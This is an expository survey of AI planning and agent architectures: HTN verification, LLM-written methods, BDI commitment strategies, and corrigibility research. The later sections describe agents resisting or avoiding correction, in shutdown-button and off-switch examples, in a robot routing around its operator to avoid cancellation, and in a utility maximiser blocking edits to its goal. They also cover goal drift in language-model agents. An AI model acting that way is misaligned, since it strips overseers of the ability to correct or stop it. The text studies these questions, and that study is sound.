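Their proof encodes vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether $k$ junctions in a network are enough to touch every corridor, as a plan to be checked. Each corridor becomes a compound task with two methods, one for each of its end junctions, and each junction becomes a primitive action. If there are $m$ corridors, the plan contains every junction's action exactly $m$ times. There is also one task for each junction to be left out of the cover, and each of these tasks uses up all $m$ copies of a single junction's action. The corridor tasks can then use only the actions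 of the $k$ remaining junctions, and filler tasks absorb any leftover actions. Working out which method produced which action therefore means solving the vertex cover problem. The actions have no preconditions or effects, and the decomposition is only two levels deep, so the difficulty doesn't come from complicated domains.

Someone who has only a log of the robot's actions may find it hard to establish whether the robot followed the approved procedures. The practical remedy is to have the planner save its decomposition and label each action with the subtask it came from, so the checker doesn't have to guess. Fixing the order of subtasks, as the parcel robot's two methods do, also helps. Behnke and colleagues show that checking then takes polynomial time, much like parsing a sentence. The same results apply to a program that infers somebody else's task from their actions. If the program has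 seen only the beginning of the plan, the general problem is undecidable.

### Putting the purpose back

Because a compound task in a pure HTN has no effects, Deliver(parcel, room2) is defined only by its methods. If someone leaves PutDown out of the Fetch-and-carry method, the planner will leave the robot in room 2 still holding the parcel and count the task as done. The problem doesn't specify that the parcel should end up in room 2, so neither the planner nor a checker can detect the mistake. The lack of an explicit goal also makes the robot less flexible. If a trolley blocks the hall, a person who knew why the robot was making the trip would think of using the connecting door, but the planner is limited to the moves listed in its methods.

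One response is to decompose goals. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) describes hierarchical goal networks as breaking goals into subgoals, whereas an HTN breaks tasks into subtasks. Goal-task networks allow both in the same problem. Fetch-and-carry could become a method for the goal At(p, d), with At(robot, s), Holding(p) and At(robot, d) as subgoals. The robot would then have nothing to do if a colleague had already delivered the parcel. If the hall were blocked, the planner could use any available action that gets the robot to room 2, including a move through the connecting door.

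Restoring the purpose gives back some of the freedom that the methods took away, so the vase is at risk again. The advantage of a mixed network is that its author can make each item either a task or a goal. "Have the parcel scanned" can be a task, because someone wants the scan carried out, while "be in room 2" can be a goal, because only the result matters.

*Task insertion* also loosens control. The planner still has to decompose the original task, but it may add actions that no method includes. If the methods don't account for a closed door, the planner can insert an action that opens it. Behnke and colleagues note that insertion also makes the existence of a plan decidable, since the planner can directly add whatever a long chain of repeated decompositions would have contributed. But while the methods still determine what a plan must contain, they no longer restrict what else it can contain.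 For example, the planner may push aside a trolley in the hall, and no method prevents it from pushing the trolley in front of the fire exit.

### When a language model writes the missing methods

Writing methods is slow, and language models can produce plausible procedures for almost anything. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built ChatHTN to use a language model only where a human-written method is missing. It plans in the usual way until no method leads to a plan for a compound task. It then prompts ChatGPT for a sequence of primitive tasks, giving it the compound task, the current state and the operators.

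The model's answer may be wrong, and a pure HTN has no way to test it. In ChatHTN, each compound task therefore has preconditions and effects. After the steps for a task, ChatHTN adds a *verifier task*, an action that changes nothing but has the task's intended effects as its preconditions. If the parcel isn't in room 2 at that point, the planner can't apply the verifier and rejects the attempt.

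Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN on package transport, a household robot, and search and rescue. They removed methods one at a time, then removed all the methods for one task. With GPT-4-turbo, ChatHTN always found a plan within the five attempts allowed, usually on the first. The hardest case was the top-level transport task, which took four or five attempts without its main method. When the problem was made unsolvable, ChatGPT still generated steps, but ChatHTN correctly returned no plan. The researchers were surprised that plans could fail even when most of the decompositions came from reliable human-written methods, because the model's steps interacted badly with them. ChatHTN therefore verifies the human-written decompositions too.

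Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe ChatHTN as provably sound, meaning that any plan it returns achieves the tasks it was given. This is a weaker guarantee than people get from writing all the methods themselves. Suppose Through-the-hall is missing and the model has to supply the steps for GoTo(room2). It may well propose Move(room1, room2), which takes the robot past the vase. The verifier accepts this because the move is executable and the robot ends up in room 2. For that task, people are guaranteed only that the robot will arrive, as they would be with a classical planner, and not that it will follow a route a person approved. A stronger model than GPT-4-turbo would fail the verifier less often and might choose better routes, but the verifier would still check only the end state.

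Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended ChatHTN to learn reusable methods from the model's answers. If the model supplies the steps for rescuing a survivor called Maria by drone, the planner replaces Maria and her location with variables. It then works backwards from the intended effects to find the conditions under which the same steps would succeed, much as STRIPS computed its kernels. The planner can then use the resulting method for other survivors. In tests on transport and on search and rescue, this reduced the number of calls to the model, and the planner solved at least as many problems because fewer calls meant fewer chances of a wrong answer.

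The learned methods are cruder than human-written ones because they are fixed sequences of primitive actions. They cannot repeat a step as often as needed, so a method learned from a site with two survivors rescues exactly two. Success rates were also low when the missing method was at the top of the hierarchy, because the model then had to write an entire plan, which could run to more than 50 actions in the transport problems. One advantage for control is that a person can read the learned methods and reject a bad one before the planner reuses it. Nobody did this in Xu and Muñoz-Avila's experiments, and the program deleted its learned methods after each problem.

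A language model can also help without changing the methods. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had nine models write search heuristics, which estimate how promising each partial decomposition is. On seven standard domains with fully ordered subtasks, a configuration chosen in advance solved more problems than either of two established general-purpose heuristics. With the best model's heuristic for each problem, the planner solved about as many as PANDA, a leading HTN planner. The model influences only which permitted decompositions the planner tries first. A bad heuristic may slow the search or cause the planner to miss a plan, but it cannot produce a plan that sends the robot through the doorway.

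## What do beliefs, desires and intentions add to a goal?

A goal formula specifies what an agent should achieve, and HTN methods restrict how it may do so. Neither records whether the agent has decided to pursue the goal now. This hardly matters for a robot with one parcel, but a robot with five parcels and a low battery can't pursue all its goals at once, so it needs to record which ones it has decided to pursue. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store this decision as an intention. The idea came from philosophy, then logicians gave it exact definitions, and programmers kept the parts a computer could run quickly.

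### Wanting and intending

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that treating an intention as a combination of desires and beliefs, as philosophers often had, leaves out planning. People frequently settle on plans in advance, and occasionally they have to choose between options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. For example, a reader might think the library and the bookshop are equally good places to get a book. Once she decides on the bookshop, she checks its opening hours and ignores the library's.

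Intentions, unlike desires, also have to be consistent with each other. Someone can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one. Intending both would be irrational, because she believes that she can't do both.

Bratman used this demand for consistency to show that a deliberate act can be a poor guide to the intention behind it. Suppose a player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and she knows this. Each target is hard to hit, so trying for both is sensible. If she hits target 1 through skill, she hits it intentionally. But if this means she intended to hit target 1, then by symmetry she also intended to hit target 2, and her intentions were inconsistent. Bratman concluded that she must have intended something, but not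 necessarily to hit target 1. If the same holds for machines, observing an agent's behaviour cannot replace a stored record of its intentions.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the philosophy into the IRMA design. The paper starts from the premise that deciding takes time, and the world may change while an agent is working out the best action. Intentions save some of that time. An agent that intends to attend a meeting can concentrate on how to get there, ignore options that would make it miss the meeting, and plan the rest of the day on the assumption that it will attend.

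An agent's plans should be partial, because fixing every detail early rules out too many later options. For example, an agent that intends to buy a book but hasn't decided how to pay can spend all its cash at lunch and use a card at the bookshop. If it had already decided to pay cash, spending it all at lunch would conflict with its plan.

In IRMA, one component proposes means to ends that the agent already intends, and another proposes options when the environment changes. Every option goes through a *compatibility filter*. Suppose the parcel robot is carrying a parcel to room 2 when it notices a second one in the hall. Its gripper is full, so the filter discards the option of picking up the second parcel, and the robot never weighs the two errands against each other. A separate *override* lists events, such as a fire alarm, that make the robot deliberate about an incompatible option anyway,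 though it may still decide to keep its original intention. The filter saves time only if it runs much faster than deliberation, so Bratman and colleagues were willing to consider filters that sometimes let through or block the wrong option.

### When does a commitment end?

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, specified the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. The basic notion is a *persistent goal*, which Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, define in a slightly revised form:

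$$\mathrm{PGOAL}(x,p,q) = \mathrm{BEL}(x,\neg p) \wedge \mathrm{GOAL}(x,\Diamond p) \wedge \mathrm{UNTIL}\big(\mathrm{BEL}(x,p) \vee \mathrm{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p) \vee \mathrm{BEL}(x,\neg q),\ \mathrm{GOAL}(x,\Diamond p)\big)$$

Here ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "from now on". Agent $x$ believes that $p$ is false and has the goal that $p$ become true. It keeps this goal until it believes that $p$ is true, that $p$ will never be true, or that $q$ is false.

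The condition $q$ is the agent's reason for having the goal, and it makes the commitment *relativized*. Let $p$ be At(parcel, room2) and $q$ be the condition that Ana, who works in room 2, needs the parcel today. If the robot learns that Ana has gone home ill, it may stop, even though the parcel is still in room 1 and could still be delivered. The STRIPS execution monitor couldn't have stopped for this reason, because it checked whether the goal was true or still reachable and had no record of why anyone wanted it. Without $q$, the agent is what Levesque and colleagues call fanatically committed.

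One goal can also be the reason for another. The robot may have the goal of holding the parcel because it has the goal of delivering it, so it gives up the holding goal if a colleague delivers the parcel first. An agent *intends* an action when it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that it was doing it. If the robot accidentally knocks the parcel into room 2, it hasn't carried out an intention to deliver the parcel, even though the parcel is in the right place.

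All three ways of ending the commitment depend on the agent's beliefs, so a robot that delivers the parcel to the wrong room will drop the goal if it believes the room is the right one.

Commitments shared by a team need an extra condition. Levesque and colleagues imagine two drivers, A and B, with A leading until B knows the way home. If each has only an individual commitment, A may realise that he doesn't know the way, drop the goal and speed off, leaving B puzzled. Under their definition of a joint commitment, a driver who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible must adopt the goal of making this known to both. The need to communicate follows from this definition rather than from a separate rule. The definition assumes that such communication is always possible.

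### Foreseeing pain without intending it

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic notion alongside belief and goal, rather than defining it in terms of them. It represents each world the agent considers possible as a tree with a single past and a branching future, whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. If the robot doesn't know whether a trolley is blocking the hall, it has at least two trees, one with the trolley and one without. A statement is *optional* if it is true on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them. The robot might believe it is optional that the parcel will reach room 2, and inevitable that its battery will eventually run down.

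For every tree of futures that an agent believes possible, there is a goal tree containing only the branches it would like to follow, and for every goal tree there is an intention tree containing only the branches it has committed to. An agent can therefore have a goal only if it believes that some course of action could achieve it. If it intends a basic action as its next step, it will attempt the action, but the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds.

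Rao and Georgeff designed the logic to handle side effects. A patient intends to have a tooth filled ($f$) and is certain that this always brings pain ($p$). She doesn't intend the pain. In their logic, these three statements can all be true together:

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(f) \wedge \mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{inevitable}\ \Box(f \supset p)) \wedge \neg\mathrm{INTEND}(p)$$

Whether the patient intends the pain or only foresees it affects her behaviour. If she intended it, then on Bratman's account she would look for ways to bring it about and reject an anaesthetic as incompatible with her plans. Because she only foresees it, she can bring a painkiller.

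Cohen and Levesque's logic has trouble with this case because it requires every world in which the agent's goals come true to be one the agent believes possible. Fillings hurt in every world the patient believes possible, so they hurt in all her goal worlds too, and the pain counts as a goal. Cohen and Levesque can avoid a *persistent* goal of pain only if she might someday stop believing that fillings hurt. Rao and Georgeff instead allow extra goal worlds that the agent doesn't believe possible. If fillings are painless in one of them, she doesn't feel pain in every goal world, so the pain isn't a goal.

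The device works, but "intend" in the logic still doesn't mean what it ordinarily means. An agent that intends $f$ and also intends that $f$ imply $p$ must still intend $p$. It also intends every logical truth, however complicated. Foreseeing harm without intending it does not prevent the harm. The classical planner that broke the vase had also predicted that it would break.

### From logic to a program that runs

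Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents*, rejected having an agent choose its actions by proving theorems in such a logic, because a proof can take unlimited time and the agent has to act before the situation changes. They instead described a simplified version of the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which SRI International had developed in the 1980s. In the simplified version, beliefs are plain facts about the present, with no "either/or" or "if/then" statements. People write a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a context in which it applies, and a body of actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of partly executed plans, much like the stack of subroutine calls in a program.

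The interpreter repeats a short cycle:

1. It takes an event from a queue. The event may be a new belief or a new goal.
2. It finds the *applicable* plans, whose trigger matches the event and whose context is true.
3. It selects one of them.
4. If the event was a subgoal of an existing intention, it puts the plan on top of that intention's stack. Otherwise, it starts a new intention.
5. It chooses an intention and executes the next step, either by performing an action or by posting a subgoal as a new event.
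6. If the step fails, it tries another applicable plan for the same goal. If there isn't one, the goal fails, and so does the plan that posted it.

In step 2, PRS only matches patterns and fills in variables. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, explain that this puts an upper limit on its reaction time, and that unrestricted deduction would remove the limit. For more careful choices, a designer can add *metalevel* plans, which are about the agent's own goals and intentions. These take longer, but an urgent event can interrupt them.

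### The parcel robot in AgentSpeak

Anand Rao published AgentSpeak, a small language for BDI agents, in 1996. In the program below, `+` marks an event and `!` marks a goal. Each plan has its trigger before the colon, its context between the colon and the arrow, and its body after the arrow. Capital letters are variables, and the numbers are comments.

```
at(robot, room3).  at(parcel, room1).  empty(gripper).
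door(room1, room2).

/* 1 */ +request(P, D) : true
          <- !deliver(P, D).
/* 2 */ +!deliver(P, D) : at(P, S) & empty(gripper)
          <- !go(S); take(P); !go(D); putdown(P).
/* 3 */ +!go(D) : at(robot, D)
          <- true.
/* 4 */ +!go(D) : at(robot, X) & door(X, D)
          <- move(X, D).
/* 5 */ +!go(D) : at(robot, X)
          <- move(X, hall); move(hall, D).
```

Suppose someone asks for the parcel in room 2, the connecting door has jammed, and the interpreter selects the first applicable plan in the file. The robot's sensors update its beliefs after each action.

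| Event or step | What the interpreter does | Intention afterwards, newest plan first |
|---|---|---|
| request(parcel, room2) | Plan 1 matches and starts a new intention. | 1 |
| !deliver(parcel, room2) | Plan 2 applies, with S = room1. | 2, 1 |
| !go(room1) | Room 3 has no door to room 1, so only plan 5 applies. | 5, 2, 1 |
| Two moves | The robot reaches room 1, and plan 5 is complete. | 2, 1 |
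| take(parcel) | The robot takes the parcel. | 2, 1 |
| !go(room2) | Plans 4 and 5 both apply, and the interpreter picks plan 4. | 4, 2, 1 |
| move(room1, room2) | The move fails, so the interpreter replaces plan 4 with plan 5. | 5, 2, 1 |
| Two moves | The robot reaches room 2 through the hall. | 2, 1 |
| putdown(parcel) | The robot puts the parcel down, and the interpreter deletes the intention. | none |

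Plans 2 and 5 look much like the HTN methods for the same errand. But an HTN planner works out every step before the robot moves, whereas this robot acts as soon as it has chosen its next step. So it didn't have to know about the jammed door in advance, but if room 2 is locked, it will find out only after carrying the parcel there.

Implemented BDI systems usually recover from failure as the robot does at the jammed door, but AgentSpeak's definition doesn't guarantee it. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, point out that an AgentSpeak agent may drop a whole intention as soon as it can't take the next step. In their example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop for soda and finds it sold out. An AgentSpeak agent may then give up on quenching its thirst. An agent in CAN, a later language, may wait indefinitely for a soda delivery. An agent in CANPLAN2,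 Sardina and Padgham's own language, gives up on soda and buys water, because soda was only a way to quench its thirst.

### How much of the theory did the programs keep?

In the logic, BEL and INTEND are operators, and axioms restrict how they combine. In his 1996 paper, Rao acknowledged that implemented systems had instead treated beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. A stack of plans can be labelled an intention without obeying the axioms. For example, one of Rao and Georgeff's axioms requires an agent to give up every intention eventually, but a robot waiting for a lift that never comes could keep its stack forever.

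The programs didn't necessarily follow Bratman either. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, records a panel discussion in which Martha Pollack, one of IRMA's designers, separated PRS from Bratman's claim that intentions focus reasoning and exclude conflicting options. A programmer can build a PRS agent that works this way, but PRS doesn't require it. The parcel robot's program has no compatibility filter, so if a request for a second parcel arrives while the robot is driving to room 1, it will adopt a second intention, and the two intentions may send it back and forth between rooms.

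Michael Georgeff argued in the same discussion that conventional software executes each task without memory of why, so it can't recover from failures unless a programmer has provided for them. A traveller who misses a train can recover because she remembers where she wants to go. The parcel robot's stack records that it is driving to room 1 as part of a delivery. But `!deliver(parcel, room2)` only triggers plan 2, and the program never tests whether the parcel has reached room 2. The robot will therefore pick up and put down a parcel that a colleague has already delivered, and, as with the HTN methods, nothing will detect a missing `putdown`.

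Such a goal is purely *procedural*. Sardina and Padgham add a *declarative* part, the state to be reached, in a construct that for the parcel could be

Goal(at(parcel, room2), !deliver(parcel, room2), lost(parcel))

The first part is the test of success, the second starts the procedure, and the third is the condition for giving up. If the parcel reaches room 2 by any means, the agent stops. If the procedure ends and the parcel isn't there, the agent tries again. With `putdown` missing, the agent would find no applicable plan on the retry because the gripper is full, but the delivery would remain open instead of counting as done.

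A program can track a goal's *life cycle* if the goal has a test of success and a condition for failure. CANPLAN2 has rules for adopting goals without an outside request. In one example, an idle cleaning robot that believes the room is dirty may adopt the goal of a clean room, and the goal fails if other work comes in. The agent adopts a goal only if it has a relevant plan, and drops the goal when it succeeds or fails. PRS could already *suspend* an intention until something explicitly reactivated it or a stated condition became true, such as fuel tank pressure falling below a threshold. Someone inspecting such an agent can therefore see whether a goal is waiting or active.

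### Shuttle faults, air combat and Sydney airport

Georgeff and Ingrand applied PRS to the Space Shuttle's reaction control system, the small jets that control the shuttle's orientation. Astronauts dealt with faults there by following written procedures, which were easy to turn into plans. *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* describes two copies of PRS working together, one holding the malfunction procedures and the other handling switches and sensors.

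In one scenario, the first copy requests that a valve be closed, and the second prompts the astronaut to move the switch. The valve takes about two seconds to respond, during which the indicator disagrees with the switch and then displays a fault pattern. Each of these signs triggers a new intention to check for a fault, so the second copy has three intentions concerning the same valve. The two checks suspend themselves to give the valve time to settle. If the indicator still shows the fault pattern after 10 seconds, the system notifies the astronaut or mission controller; otherwise, that check disappears. Keeping several suspended intentions lets PRS check for a real fault without raising a false alarm.

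The evidence for this application comes from a simulator that the team built. They planned to connect PRS to the more sophisticated simulator at NASA's Johnson Space Center but had not yet done so, and Georgeff and Ingrand report no use during a flight. The introduction to the later panel discussion nevertheless calls the system "now-famous" and lists it among the successful applications of BDI agents. The scenarios show that PRS could run realistic procedures and switch between them, but they don't include failure rates or a comparison with another program.

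Rao and Georgeff report that after developers of an air-combat simulator replaced its FORTRAN rules for pilots' reasoning with BDI plans, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. This is the most direct early evidence that the design made behaviour easier to edit. But it is a single before-and-after comparison from the people who developed the approach, and some of the gain may have come from replacing old FORTRAN code with a higher-level language.

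The most ambitious early application was OASIS, an air traffic management system. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as modelling the wind and deciding the landing order, for a total of up to 70 or 80 at a time. In 1995, OASIS was running in parallel trials at Sydney airport on live radar data. Rao and Georgeff don't report how its landing sequences compared with those of the human controllers.

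The sequencing agent treated its chosen landing order as an intention, keeping to it until all the aircraft had landed or the agent believed that the next one could no longer arrive on time. Classical decision theory would have required a new calculation whenever the wind changed, but the agent ignored such changes as long as the aircraft could still meet their assigned times.

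## When should an agent drop a goal it has adopted?

An agent could hold on to an intention for longer than OASIS did, or give it up sooner. Rao and Georgeff call the rule that decides this a *commitment strategy*, and their 1991 logic defines three:

| Strategy | The agent keeps an intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved the intention |
| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved the intention, or no longer believes that it can |
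| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved the intention, or no longer has the goal behind it |

Suppose a lift door crushes a parcel that a robot is delivering. A blindly committed robot never drops its intention to deliver it, while a single-minded robot gives up once it stops believing that delivery is possible. If the parcel is intact but nobody needs it any more, only an open-minded robot stops. Cohen and Levesque's relativized goals work like open-minded commitment, but each goal is tied to a specific reason, and the agent drops the goal when it believes that reason is gone.

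A commitment strategy doesn't specify when the agent checks whether to drop an intention. A *bold* agent checks only when it has finished its current plan, and a *cautious* agent checks before every action. A bold robot with an open-minded commitment strategy can therefore carry a parcel to room 2 before it registers that nobody there wants the parcel. In *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999) describe an ideal agent as one that deliberates whenever this would change its intentions, and never otherwise. No agent can follow this rule exactly, because it would have to know the result of deliberating before it started.

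Their simulated robot, Milou, approximates the ideal using navigation software that constantly rates its current route between 0 and 1. Milou has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B, but it finds the main door of room A closed. The only other way in is through a cluttered corridor, so the rating falls to 0.2. The drop triggers deliberation, and Milou goes to room B first. When it comes back, the door is still closed and the rating drops sharply again, but there is no other room left to visit, so Milou keeps its intention and takes the corridor.

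### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How often an agent should check whether to keep a goal depends on how long checking takes and how fast the world changes. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a test bed in which experimenters can vary both. In Tileworld, a simulated agent moves around a grid, filling holes with tiles and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear.

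Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version without tiles, in which the agent scored by reaching a hole. The agent always knew where the holes were and planned a route to one at a time. They measured *effectiveness*, the agent's score divided by the maximum possible score, and ran five games for each data point. Their agents differed in how many steps of a plan they followed before making a new one. The cautious agent took one step, an intermediate agent took four, and the bold agent completed the whole plan.

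An agent that replans more often takes longer to reach its goal. Suppose a hole is 10 steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The intermediate agent plans three times and needs 16, and the cautious agent plans ten times and needs 30. If the hole disappears after 20 units, only the cautious agent arrives too late.

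Bold agents did win when planning was slow. When planning was fast and the world changed quickly, cautious agents caught up, because a bold agent would often walk to a hole that had already disappeared. Kinny and Georgeff then gave the bold agent one extra rule, to make a new plan if its target disappeared. This agent beat the more cautious ones throughout, because it abandoned useless trips and didn't waste time reviewing plans that were still good.

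In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to buy fuel, build stockpiles and match tiles to holes by shape. Her agents used the compatibility filter from IRMA. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. More committed agents generally scored higher, although beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference.

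The most committed agent had its largest advantage over the least committed one when the world changed at an intermediate rate. In a slow world, both agents had time to consider every option. As the world sped up, time spent deliberating did more harm, but so did missing a good opportunity, because each agent could complete fewer tasks. At the slowest and fastest settings, the difference between the agents was not statistically significant. Commitment never lowered average performance in the range that Pollack tested.

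### Can the agent choose when to reconsider?

In all these experiments, the programmer fixed the agent's boldness in advance. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, had the agent decide at each step whether to act or deliberate, by estimating which was worth more. In their Tileworld, this came down to a simple test. The agent keeps going if

$$d < \frac{\bar{d}}{h}$$

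where $d$ is its distance from the target hole, $\bar{d}$ is its average distance from all squares on the grid, and $h$ is the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. If $\bar{d}$ is 10 and $h$ is 2, an agent three steps from its target keeps going, while one seven steps away stops to think, because a new hole may well be closer.

When planning took no time, this adaptive agent outperformed both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. The comparison somewhat favours the adaptive agent, because Schut and Wooldridge gave it the statistics of how holes appear, which a robot in a real building would have to learn.

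Commitment to a goal is a rule of thumb, and Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to measure how far it falls short of the optimal policy. Even a 7×7 grid has about $10^{16}$ combinations of the agent's position and the arrangement of holes, too many to compute the optimal policy, so they used approximations. On this grid, the best approximation beat Schut's adaptive BDI agent even when planning took the agent no time. On a 20×20 grid, the approximations were much cruder, and the BDI agent did better at most of the rates of change tested. Commitment therefore seems most useful when the problem is too large to solve well.

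### What if the operator changes her mind?

The Tileworld experiments measured how efficiently an agent collected points. Nobody told the agent to stop, so the experiments didn't test whether it would obey a human correction. A bold agent could ignore a message from its operator until it had completed its plan, as it would other changes. Kinny and Georgeff's best agent suggests an easy remedy. An agent can be bold about almost everything and still react at once to one kind of event, so a designer could make it react that way to a cancellation.

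The agent also needs a reason to drop the goal when the message arrives. In Cohen and Levesque's notation, a designer could give the parcel robot the goal

$$\mathrm{PGOAL}(\text{robot},\ \text{At(parcel, room2)},\ \text{Wants(operator, At(parcel, room2))})$$

If the operator cancels the delivery while the robot is on its way to room 1, the robot comes to believe that she no longer wants the delivery and drops the goal and its subgoals. If she cancels after the robot has picked up the parcel, the robot stops with the parcel in its gripper, so the designer should add a goal of putting the parcel somewhere sensible.

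All this depends on what the robot believes about the operator. If the wireless network loses her message, the robot goes on delivering. The definition lets it drop the goal when it believes she doesn't want the delivery, and being unsure isn't enough. The designer could instead have the robot stop unless the operator has confirmed the order in the last ten minutes. A lost message would then cause a missed delivery instead of an unwanted one.

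Other people can also manipulate the robot's belief about whether the operator still wants the delivery. A colleague who wants the robot for his own errand can send a false cancellation, and one who wants the parcel moved can block a real one. The robot might even manipulate its own belief. Suppose its planner can predict when the robot will drop a goal, and one of two routes passes the operator's desk, where she is likely to cancel. The planner chooses the route that avoids her because only that one reliably ends with the parcel in room 2. Changing the goal to "the parcel is in room 2 or the operator doesn't want it there" creates a different problem, because the robot could achieve that goal by talking her out of the delivery.

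The AgentSpeak robot would do neither. Its five plans don't mention the operator, and it can't predict its own future goals. It is easy to correct because it can't represent resisting correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) accept that simple agents are easy to switch off, and say the problem arises with agents capable enough to consider disabling the switch.

### An agent that foresees the edit

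Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. They argue that a utility maximiser normally has a reason to resist. If an agent maximises $U$ and its programmers are about to replace $U$ with $U^*$, the agent evaluates the replacement using $U$. A future in which it pursues $U^*$ will usually contain less of what $U$ rewards, so the agent does better by preventing the edit. This remains true even if it knows that the programmers meant to give it $U^*$ in the first place. Storing the goal in a readable form does not remove this incentive.

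"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down if somebody presses the button, and it should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal utility. The obvious solution is to give the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down if somebody does.

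It is hard to set $c$ correctly. Suppose the robot can earn 90 from its deliveries and there is a 50% chance that the operator presses the button. If the robot leaves the button alone, it expects $45 + 0.5c$. Jamming the button takes some time and leaves the robot with 85 for certain, so it does that if $c$ is below 80. It could also drive into furniture until the operator is sure to press the button, which guarantees it $c$ and is worthwhile if $c$ is above 90. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can gain by preventing shutdown if the reward for it is too low, or by provoking shutdown if the reward is too high.

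A reward of exactly 90 removes both incentives in this example. But the robot is then indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to repair a broken one. Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties for deception doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent would still have a reason to search for forms of influence that the penalty's definition missed. In 2015, they knew of no proposal that met all their conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates. According to the paper, this meets all the conditions except the one about new agents, which needs an extension. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

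People also disagree about the conditions an agent should meet regarding shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies them only in specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage a shutdown request.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

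Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance to a delivery being worth 60 to the operator and a 30% chance to its being worth −80, perhaps because the parcel contains something that mustn't leave room 1. Acting at once has an expected value of 42 − 24 = 18, and switching off is worth 0. If the operator knows which case is true and decides rationally, waiting for her has an expected value of 42, since she allows the good delivery and stops the bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. A relativized goal makes the robot stop when it learns that the operator has changed her mind, but gives it no reason to learn this or to keep the switch working.

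The result depends on how often the operator chooses correctly. If she is right only 60% of the time in either case, waiting is worth 15.6, and the robot does better by bypassing her. The break-even point is about 64%. If the robot is certain that the delivery is good, it does better by bypassing her whenever there is any chance she will make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it appropriate for a self-driving car to ignore its only passenger if that passenger is a toddler, but a robot that is wrongly certain would ignore a competent adult in the same way.

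The game also assumes away much of the difficulty. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the agent must already be trying to maximise the human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. *The Veto Variable* adds that a robot that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, get that information and decide for itself. Soares and colleagues also argue that uncertainty doesn't help if the programmers wrongly specify how the agent should learn what people want. Their example is an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

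### Language models that drop goals, and ones that keep them

A language-model agent usually receives its goal as text in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. No separate rule determines when it should drop the goal. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had to maximise profits or minimise carbon emissions while under pressure towards the other aim from emails and news articles, none of which contained an instruction to switch. A drift score of 0.2 means the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the assigned goal was 20 percentage points lower than without the pressure. When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profits and from 0.25 to 0.37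 for emissions. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

Another experiment tested whether a model could drop a temporary goal. The prompt told it to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then cut emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after a profit phase of only 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64. The models failed more by keeping their old, polluting stocks than by buying new ones. In BDI terms, they kept an intention after the reason for it had gone.

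Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier actions. Replacing the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length mostly reduced the drift, so distance from the prompt was probably not the main cause. When they replaced only the models' earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. They treat this evidence as suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

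*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models barely drifted over 30 steps of the same pressure, but several drifted after taking over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant.

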